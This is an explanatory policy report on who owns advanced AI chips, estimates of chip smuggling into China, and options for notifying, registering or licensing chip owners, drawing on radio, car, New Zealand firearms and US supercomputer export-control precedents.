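# Licensing and registering the owners of advanced AI chips

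## AI chips, who owns them, and why governments might register them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, cost about $34,000 at its release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

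Several proposals go further. Some would have a government keep a chip register, a record of identified chips, their owners and their locations. Others would make it illegal to possess such chips without a licence. Governments already register or license cars, guns, drones and radioactive sources. Whether they should do the same for AI chips depends first on how the chips are traded and shipped, who ends up with them, and how much anyone already knows about this.

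### From the designer to the tenant

Engineers at Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei spend a year or longer designing an AI chip. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the result is a detailed plan of the chip's physical layout, which the designer shares with a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' plans. For nearly all leading chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei has had to use a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. TSMC also packages the chips, joining the processor to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and only after this step is a chip finished and able to be counted.

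Advanced AI chips would be easy to count when they are manufactured. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk said that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide can make them, and that manufacturers already mark the chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. The designer and the foundry together know how many chips of each model were made, but not who will own them a year later.

Once its chips are packaged, Nvidia sells them to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers with other companies' components and supply the servers to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this is why the company has trouble tracking its products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). A server may also pass through a distributor and a reseller. Each firm has invoices for its own purchase and sale, but none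 needs to know about the rest of the supply chain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every transaction along the way is an opportunity for smuggling.

Google's TPUs have passed through fewer companies. Broadcom supplies them to Google, which runs them in its own data centres, so until recently Google could account for nearly all of them. That is changing because outside customers such as Anthropic planned to buy TPUs in 2026.

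The data centre and its tenant are at the end of the chain. The operator knows where a server is and who pays to use it, but often only the tenant knows what it computes. It can also be unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI notes, in explaining its ownership figures, that a technology company may share a data centre's chips with outside investors through a joint venture, or pledge them as collateral for a loan. Microsoft rents some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. The rules for a register would have to define which of these parties counts as the owner.

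### How many chips exist, and who has them

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and real performance varies with the task.

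By this measure, the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The figure is close to the number of chips only by coincidence. It is already out of date, because the capacity that designers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and TPU shipments alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If sales have kept growing at that rate, the stock in December 2026 is perhaps double the March figure.

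Epoch AI estimates that five US "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, mostly in TPUs, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 3 percent.

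No reliable breakdown exists for the remaining fifth or so, but most of it probably belongs to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and there are at least dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Other owners include ordinary businesses and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. States own little. Projects that foreign governments support in their national interest, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of that hardware.

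All these shares are estimates based on revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending, and they can be far off. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had in effect counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total.

The companies that develop the leading AI models are mostly not the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025. The last column draws on Epoch AI's ownership data.

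| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

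Together the five used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear on a list of owners, although they are two of the three largest users in the table.

### Why sellers' accounts do not show where the chips are

Nvidia's revenue figures do not show where its chips are. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, the company booked $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) takes these figures from the company's annual report. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". At least $21 billion worth of goods billed to Singapore therefore went to other countries. This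 is not in itself evidence of smuggling, since multinational companies often pay their bills from one office. Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which does not show where the chips are either, and its latest annual report says that the end customer and the shipping location may differ.

Chip vendors recognise revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The vendor can therefore record the sale before the chip has reached anyone who will use it.

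Outsiders have tried to estimate where the chips are by other means. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to identify individual sites, and by September 2026 it covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a calculation from customs records that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share higher, at about an eighth of the world's total, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figures differ largely because they cover different things. Chinese companies bought about 5 percent through legal channels. The customs calculation counts chips that ended up in China, and ChinaTalk adds the foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely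 through the cloud.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

In May 2025 Huang dismissed the idea that smugglers were getting Nvidia's best hardware into China. Caro quotes him as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden buyer, place or use. Huang added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and spoke of leaks along the path, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia therefore no longer disputes that smuggling happens, though its scale has to be estimated.

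*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was the first detailed attempt to estimate the scale of AI chip smuggling. Part of its evidence came from three online marketplaces on the Chinese side of the trade, where CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 GPUs per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which would imply a total of roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

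Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The first, based on exports, starts with a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, compiled from indictments and investigative journalism, that total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The second, based on resale in China, multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, as CNAS had done. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export method and 700,000 from the resale method.

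| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three results are compatible but not independent. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's range is probably too narrow because it averages the two sides as though their errors were unrelated, even though several cases appear on both lists.

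Two cases supply about nine-tenths of the database's total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly only that servers worth $510 million reached China, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may have some other explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there. Senators questioned Huang about Megaspeed at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking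 Committee*).

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers values as low as 10 percent and well above half. The lowest resulting estimates of smuggled chips would mean that most of them have already led to an indictment or at least an investigation, while the highest would mean that most of China's AI computing power was smuggled in.

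Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion but do not narrow the range much. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and lies on a route that investigators already suspected. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that works from public records, searched six months of government records for signs of diverted chips and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

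Even the high estimate would not put China level with the United States, since it is less than a third of what Google owns. But the median estimate would be a lot of computing power for a single developer, slightly more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

### Where the proposal came from and what it is for

The idea of a chip register is older than the large smuggling cases. Researchers in AI governance discussed it as "stock and flow accounting", in which owners would declare to a regulator, in real time, which uniquely numbered chips they hold, and would face penalties for undeclared transfers. They looked for precedents in controls on fissile material, firearms and cars. The 2023 Asterisk essay, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, outlined a registry that would list each chip's number and owner and record when the chip changed hands, broke or went out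 of service. A government agency seemed to the author the most plausible keeper, but the essay also considered an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, included an international registry of AI chips among its policy options.

The Asterisk essay was mainly about domestic oversight of AI development. A government that wants to know who could train a very powerful model can start by asking who has enough chips to do it. But a list of owners is of limited use for this, and a domestic regulator needs a record of how chips are used at least as much. Five companies own most of the chips and publish enough for outsiders to estimate their shares, and AI developers often rent their chips. The essay also recognized that a large owner's chips might serve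 one enormous training run or many small projects, and therefore proposed that anyone with a large number of chips register training runs in advance.

Enforcing export controls calls for a different register. It should cover smaller cloud companies, distributors and resellers, often outside the United States, and record where the chips are and who controls the company that bought them. In the Megaspeed case, somebody had to compare the chips the company had imported with those in its data centres. An authority with an up-to-date register could make that comparison routinely. The register would still depend on honest entries or some check of the hardware, which is why the proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress focuses on location verification. It would very likely not cover chips in China, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there and a Chinese buyer would therefore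 have no duty to report anything.

The most demanding use of a register is to check compliance with an international agreement, such as a limit on how much computing power each country may devote to training AI. The register must then be complete. An exporting state benefits from each diverted chip it finds, even if it misses others, but the parties to a treaty would want to know that no large stock is uncounted. The low and high estimates of smuggling differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The United States and its allies also could not draw up such a register alone, because only China could supply the production records for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that China now gets more of its AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, at least on paper.

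No state is known to keep a chip-by-chip register of owners today. Feldgoise's account of how BIS detects diversion lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad, but no register. Malaysia is the closest publicly known case. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that he had formed a task force to tighten regulation (Fortune, 2025). Monitoring arriving shipments would not by itself have shown the Malaysian government who owned the chips after the first resale. CNAS has drafted an amendment to the US export rules that would impose a duty to notify, which is a lighter obligation than registration or a licence.

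## Licence, registration and notification: what each duty requires

A duty to notify, like the one CNAS has drafted, requires someone to tell an authority about an event such as a sale, a theft or a move to another building. The person does not have to wait for a reply. Registration requires someone to enter a thing or its holder in an official record, and usually to correct the entry when the facts change. A licence is official permission to hold, sell or use a thing, and it is illegal to do so without one.

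| Duty | What an official learns | What an official can refuse | What an official can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | That an event took place, and who took part | Nothing | Nothing |
| Registration | What exists, who has it and where, if the entries are true | Only a defective entry | Nothing, though failing to register may be an offence |
| Licence | Whatever the applicant has to prove | Permission | Permission |

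A licence does not necessarily create a record of what its holder owns. An official can license a hundred gun owners without knowing how many guns they have. A seller who must notify an authority of a sale and then wait 30 days in case an official objects needs permission, even if the statute calls the duty notification. In New Zealand, ammunition sellers currently only have to notify the regulator that they intend to sell, but from July 2027 they will need its approval first, according to the Firearms Safety Authority, the police unit that ran the country's gun licensing until September 2026.

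### What a licence attaches to

A driving licence attaches to a person and covers any car of the right class. A radio station's licence attaches mainly to a place and the apparatus in it. A permit to buy one gun attaches to a transaction, as do US export licences for chips. A licence can also attach to an item. *Review of Firearms Control in New Zealand* (Thorp, 1997), a report by a retired judge, recommended three-year licences, each for a specific firearm.

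Licensing people lets an official examine each applicant, but the official may never learn what the applicant later buys. Licensing places suits equipment that is hard to move, because inspectors know where to go. Licensing transactions lets an official decide on every sale, but gives little control over what the buyer does afterwards. Licensing items provides the most information, but requires a decision for each item unless a single licence can list thousands. These approaches can be combined, as in the United States, which both approves each transfer of a machine gun and records each gun.

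### Early radio: licences that officials could not refuse

In August 1904 Britain's Postmaster General, Lord Stanley, asked the House of Commons to make licences compulsory for wireless telegraphy. He said the government needed control over wireless in time of danger, and that he did not want a private monopoly to grow up that the state might later have to buy (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 1904).

Experimenters worried about the bill, and Stanley offered them a clause "merely requiring registration", though in law they still needed a licence. He promised that his department would not refuse one for experiments without his personal approval, and the Act as passed required him to grant one once an applicant satisfied him that experiments were the sole purpose. He could still attach conditions. Thomas Lough, an MP who had planned to oppose the bill, replied that long experience had made him sceptical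 of ministers' promises. According to Hansard, the House voted the next day to exempt experimenters from any rent or royalty and to have the whole Act expire in July 1906 unless Parliament renewed it.

The Science Museum Group holds one of the resulting licences, *Experimental Form 1 (Licence to use Wireless Telegraph), 1905*, made out to Ernest Dundas Gledall. Parliament later went further in the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949*, which generally barred the Postmaster General from refusing or revoking a British subject's licence for scientific research in wireless. He could decide only whether research was the applicant's sole purpose. A chip law could treat universities the same way if someone could check how they used the chips.

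The United States created a licence of this sort without fully intending to. The Radio Act of 1912 required every transmitting station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, and set many of the technical rules itself. Private stations, for example, needed special authority to use wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power, a rule that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). The Secretary could punish operators who broke the rules, but it was less clear whether he could refuse an applicant a licence.

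Herbert Hoover, who became Commerce Secretary in 1921, refused to renew the Intercity Radio Company's licence when it expired that November, because its station interfered with others nearby. The company, which had run a wireless telegraph service from New York since January 1920, sued, and the D.C. Circuit sided with it in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923). The judges relied partly on the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, who had said when Congress was considering the licensing bill that issuing the licences was "compulsory", according to a case brief, *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*. Hoover could choose a wavelength that would reduce the interference, but he had to find one and issue the licence.

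The Zenith case removed most of the Secretary's remaining power over radio stations. Zenith's Chicago station, WJAZ, was allowed to broadcast only two hours a week. In late 1925 the company moved it to a frequency reserved for Canada, in effect daring the government to sue. In April 1926 Judge James Wilkerson ruled that the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no power to limit the number of stations or assign their frequencies, and the Acting Attorney General agreed that summer. Stations then chose their own frequencies and power, and some claimed property rights in the wavelengths they used. By early 1927 there were 732 broadcasting stations, many of them interfering with each other.

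Throughout these years the government kept a register of licensed stations and published lists of them, but it had no power to refuse a licence. Congress gave it that power in the Radio Act of 1927, which allowed a new Federal Radio Commission to license a station only if this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In May 1928 the commission told 164 stations that they would lose their licences unless they met this standard, and 62 of them disappeared.

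Discretion also worked against small stations. Most of the stations that closed were small and poorly funded, and educational stations often ended up with daytime hours on shared frequencies. Chip licensing could have a similar effect. A large cloud company can afford the lawyers and security staff needed to satisfy a broad public-interest test, while a small neocloud or a university may not. Requiring the authority to license anyone who meets published conditions avoids much of this problem, but the authority then cannot act on a danger that the conditions do not cover.

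### Cars: a licence before there was a test

Britain's Motor Car Act 1903, which took effect in January 1904, required owners to register their cars with the local council and display the number it gave them. Drivers needed a licence, which cost five shillings a year. The council had to issue one to any applicant who was old enough and not disqualified, and there was no driving test. A court could take the licence away after certain convictions.

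The driving licence thus worked as registration for a newcomer and as a real licence for an offender. The Road Traffic Act 1934 made a test compulsory for new drivers from 1935. Councils had by then been issuing licences for three decades, so the test added a condition to a working system.

The same approach would let a government start a chip register quickly and decide later who is fit to own chips, which is a harder question. But three decades would be far too long to wait, because the AI chip market is growing so fast. A chip law that starts with few requirements would need a fixed review date or a power to add conditions by regulation.

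### New Zealand: registering guns, then licensing owners, then both

New Zealand's Arms Act of 1920 required gun owners to register their weapons, buyers to get a permit for each purchase and dealers to record their sales. Within 12 years the police had about 200,000 firearms on record, according to *A Turning Point for Firearms Regulation* (Swinton, 2019), a history and analysis by a US government lawyer. In 1934 Parliament allowed the police to deny or revoke the registration of anyone they thought unfit to have a gun. From then on registration worked as a licence, the reverse of what had happened in American radio.

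The system used paper records. Parliament ended the registration of shotguns in 1930 and brought back a permit for them in 1968, which the police filed in a central index in Wellington. Records of rifles and pistols were kept in 16 offices around the country. Owners were slow to report changes of address. In 1967 the police began checking every owner in person, at low priority. Six years later they estimated that they needed another 11 years to finish, and that they would then probably have to start again because so much would have changed. Of the entries they had checked, 66 percent contained some wrong information.

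The police gave up the check and looked for a system that would cost no more, have gun owners' support and concentrate on keeping guns from unfit people. An internal police report of 1982 argued against any register. According to Swinton, the report said that a register would not help to prevent or detect crime, that the police could not afford to turn the incomplete paper files into an accurate record, that people who commit shootings would not register their guns anyway, and that the money would be better spent on vetting owners. *Identifying the Value of Firearm Registration* (Loan, 2019), a policy consultant's case for a register, describes the same report differently. In Loan's account, the police thought registration an invaluable aid to investigation but saw no link between registering guns and controlling them. In both accounts, the police thought the existing records were beyond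 repair.

Parliament passed a new Arms Act in 1983 with little opposition. The police minister, Benjamin Couch, summed up its message as "it is the person and not the firearm that is the danger". Michael Connelly, an MP who supported the bill, was surprised that it contained no register when the use of firearms was rising.

To get a licence under the Act, a newcomer had to name two references, pass a written test and satisfy the police that they were a "fit and proper" person. The licence lasted for life and allowed its holder to buy any number of ordinary rifles and shotguns and trade them with other licensed owners without telling the government. Pistols and a few other weapons still needed a permit for each purchase. People who already owned guns lawfully went through only a computer check for convictions, with further inquiries where necessary. By the end of 1985 the police had issued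 290,000 licences, but they had not compared the new licence holders with the old registration papers. Nor did they try to account for the 20,000 or so guns known to be lost or stolen.

Two mass shootings exposed weaknesses in owner licensing. In 1990 David Gray murdered 13 people at Aramoana, near Dunedin. He had a licence and legally owned six semi-automatic weapons, and had received only the limited vetting because he was already on the old register. Thorp's review in 1997 found that under owner licensing the police could not know how many guns the public or each owner had, or ensure that guns passed only to licensed people. It recommended combining licences with registration from 1999, but successive governments did not do so.

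The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 also had a licence. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques noted that he had only recently arrived in New Zealand, where he had no family and few connections, and that his licence enabled him to obtain the semi-automatic rifles he used. The failure was mainly in vetting. A register would have shown the police what he was buying, if someone had checked it, but it would not have given them legal grounds to stop a licensed man from buying another legal rifle. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within weeks and legislated for a new register in 2020.

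The register opened on 24 June 2023. Owners enter the make, model and serial number of each gun and must report sales, purchases, modifications, thefts and losses, according to the launch announcement on Scoop, *Firearms Registry Delivers Professional And Modern Gun Ownership System*. They must enrol by 31 August 2028, or earlier if they buy a gun or ammunition, change address or renew their licence (Firearms Safety Authority, 2025).

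New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that 138,115 of the country's 219,955 licence holders, or 63 percent, had enrolled in the firearms registry by June 2026, with 683,435 firearms between them. It projects a total of 1.1 million guns by mid-2028. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026) shows 715,982 registered firearms at the end of August. At the average pace of the first three years, the remaining owners would all enrol in time, but they may be harder to enrol because many have had no purchase, move or renewal to prompt them. The police superintendent in charge said that for the previous forty years, police knew from licensing how many people could use guns, but the locations, numbers and types of guns each person had were "not known".

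The new records have errors too. The Firearms Safety Authority reported in June 2026 that about one in three guns needed some manual correction or update after the owner first entered it, and that 1.7 percent of entries were duplicates. Duplicates often arose when one person owned a gun, another stored it, and both registered it. Others arose when a buyer entered a second-hand gun as a new item instead of asking for a transfer. The one-in-three figure is not directly comparable with the 66 percent of the 1970s, because it counts errors that staff go on to correct, while the older figure counts errors that had been left in the files. Staff also compare the guns in owners' safes with the register when licences come up for renewal.

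The register has survived a change of government. Nicole McKee, the minister who ordered a review of it, cited concern that it was "not tackling criminal firearms use", according to Inside Government's *Firearms Registry review begins*. Gun owners complained about privacy and the work of registering. The review came out in May 2025, and Parliament then replaced the 1983 Act. The Arms Act 2026 received royal assent on 5 August, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Firearms reform*, and most of it took effect on 23 September. A new regulator separate from the police, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand, began work that day, the New Zealand Government announced. Owners still need a licence and must still register their guns. But the regulator can no longer add information to the register beyond what regulations require, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws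 locked and loaded* (2026).

It is too early to tell from New Zealand whether combining licensing with registration reduces gun crime. In an American study cited by Loan, Webster, Vernick and Hepburn traced guns recovered by police in 27 cities. In cities where the law required both licensing and registration, dealers in the same state had first sold 33.7 percent of the guns. The share was 72.7 percent in cities with only one of the two, and 84.2 percent in cities with neither. This suggests that the duties work much better together than apart. But places with both tend to have other strict gun laws, and the study measured where criminals' guns came from, not the number of crimes committed.

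Most of the problems that defeated New Zealand's first register would be smaller for a chip register. A few large companies own most of the chips and already track their equipment by computer, whereas the police had to keep track of several hundred thousand households using card files. The objection that offenders will not register also applies to smugglers, but it is weaker for chips because a diverted chip usually starts out as a lawful purchase. In those cases, the register would list the chip and an owner who had to account for it.

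### One firm with 10,000 chips

Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 H100s, worth about $340 million at their release price, and keeps them in two rented data centres. In March it sells 2,000 of them to a reseller. In September an investor whom the government bars from buying such chips takes control of the neocloud.

If the law requires only notification of sales, and took effect after the firm bought its chips, the authority first hears of the firm in March, when it learns that 2,000 chips have been sold and who bought them. It can investigate the reseller, but the chips may already have left the country. It does not know about the other 8,000 chips, and it receives no notification in September.

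Under registration, the firm has listed the serial number and address of each of its 10,000 chips. The entries for 2,000 of them should move to the reseller in March. If the reseller enters only 1,500, an official can see that 500 are missing and knows which ones to look for. If the register also records who controls each owner, it will show the change in September too. The official cannot block either event without some other law, such as export controls, but knows where to apply it.

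If owners need a licence, officials can ask who controls the firm before it buys any chips. They can refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that any new controlling investor needs approval. In September they can suspend or revoke it. But if they license owners and keep no list of chips, as New Zealand did with most guns from 1983, they will not know whether the firm should now give up 8,000 chips or 10,000. Loan argues that without a register, police find it hard to seize every gun from someone who has lost the right to have them.

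Revoking the licence would also cut off the firm's customers, who may have done nothing wrong. If revocation is the only penalty, the authority will hesitate to use it. The law would need to give the firm time to sell to another licensed owner, and to set a smaller penalty for late or careless paperwork. New Zealand's new Act provides for fines of this kind, although the regulator may take 12 to 18 months to set them up.

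The outcome of the March sale would depend on what the licence covered. If each transaction had needed a licence, an official could have examined the reseller and stopped the sale. Licences for the two data centres would have let officials set conditions on removing equipment, but would not have covered the reseller's warehouse unless it needed a licence too. If the firm's licence listed every chip by serial number, it would also serve as a register, and each sale would require an amendment.

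### Who could bear each duty

A government could place a duty on the firm in the example, or on any other party in the chain from chip designer to tenant.

| Party | Notification | Registration | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Report each batch of finished chips | Create an entry for each chip | Permission to manufacture |
| Seller | Report each sale and buyer | Register as a dealer | Permission to deal, or for each sale |
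| Owner | Report sales, losses and scrapping | List chips and who controls the company | Permission to hold chips above a set amount |
| Data-centre operator | Report chips arriving and leaving | List the site and the chips in it | Permission to run the site |
| Tenant | Report very large rentals or training runs | Register as a large user | Permission for certain uses |

It makes sense to start the record with makers, because only they can report the total number of chips made, which officials can use to check everyone else's entries. Licensing makers would add little to a register of owners. Sellers know the first buyer, but if the duty falls only on sellers, officials lose track of a chip once it is resold privately. New Zealand had this gap with guns before 2023. Dealers had to record the guns they sold, but nobody tracked most guns through private sales.

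The main duty to register probably belongs with owners, because they can be held to account for what they have, but only the building's operator can see whether the servers are still there. If the law requires "holders" to register without defining the word, a cloud company and its landlord may both register the same chips, or each may leave it to the other. In New Zealand, gun owners and the friends who store their guns have both registered the same guns. A clearer rule would define "owner", require the owner to register the chips and require the operator to confirm the entry.

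Tenants need different treatment, because they can rent a chip for an hour and never possess it. Recording each rental as a change of holder would overwhelm the register. New Zealand faced a smaller version of this problem with pest controllers who share guns, and its new Act will let them pass restricted firearms around for up to a week without updating the register. For chips, the law could require notification only for rentals above a certain size. This would cover AI developers, most of whom would not appear on a list of owners.

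## Deciding which chips count and telling one from another

These duties cannot bind anyone until the law defines which chips it covers. Owners need to know which chips they must register, and courts need to know whether an owner who failed to register a chip broke the law. The term "advanced AI chip" is not precise enough for either purpose, because gaming cards and data-centre processors do much the same arithmetic. Officials also need a way to tell two chips of the same model apart, or they cannot identify which ones are missing.

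A law can decide which chips to cover by their speed, by how many someone holds, or by their intended market. A speed test applies to each chip separately. The designer works out the score once for each model and everyone else can look it up, so this test suits a record that starts at the factory, but it ignores how many chips anyone has. A quantity test adds up a holder's chips and applies the duty once they reach a set total. That is closer to what a regulator of AI training wants to know, but nobody can tell from a single chip whether its owner is over the limit, and an owner can spread chips among several companies. A market test covers chips that the designer made or sold for data centres. It spares people who buy a card to play games, but it lets the designer decide through its marketing which chips the law covers, and a buyer can still put a gaming card in a server.

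### The speed limit for supercomputers

The United States has regulated computers by speed before. It restricted exports of high-performance computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons and aircraft, and in the 1990s it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This was easy at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and US firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003). From 1992, exporting any computer rated above 195 MTOPS required a licence.

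In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which had 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, exports needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for civilians. Between those limits, the exporter had to judge whether the customer was really a civilian. This soon went wrong when sixteen IBM computers reached the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute.

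Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, whose computer provisions are reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise, it could ship the computer. The act also required Commerce to visit every such computer after it had shipped, and to explain to Congress why it had missed any visit.

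Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the first results in *Export Controls* (1999). It counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies let 828 of the exports go ahead, objected to 101 and sent nine notices back as incomplete. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those exports unless the exporter applied again. Commerce had no system for tracking repeat applications and relied on its licensing officers' memories. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had received computers without a licence under the earlier rules. Commerce thought this number trivial, while GAO took it as a sign that agencies were finding suspect customers through the notices.

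The visits went less well. Two agents would typically spend two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. They were told to note each computer's serial number and location, whether anyone had upgraded it, who could use it remotely and whether the security looked too strict for a commercial site. Of the 390 computers exported in the first year that Commerce had to visit, it visited 104, or 27 percent. In China it visited one of 191. The Chinese government refused visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before it made an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate the arrangement required, because US rules did not yet make exporters obtain one. Outside China, Commerce visited about half.

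All 104 completed visits were "favourable", meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its permitted use. But another visit, not yet complete, had revealed that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. In May 2000 testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO said that Commerce's visits confirmed where a computer was but not what it was doing. That weakness matters less for a chip register than it did for export controllers, because a register mainly has to get location right. Access is a bigger problem for a register. Commerce had a legal duty to inspect, but in China it needed the consent of a government that had no obligation to give it.

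### How ordinary computers caught up

Commerce warned GAO that the visits would soon become impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper, but it offered no analysis of when. By January 2002 about 700 visits were outstanding, some of them to computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. The government had repeatedly raised the threshold in the meantime.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
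|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

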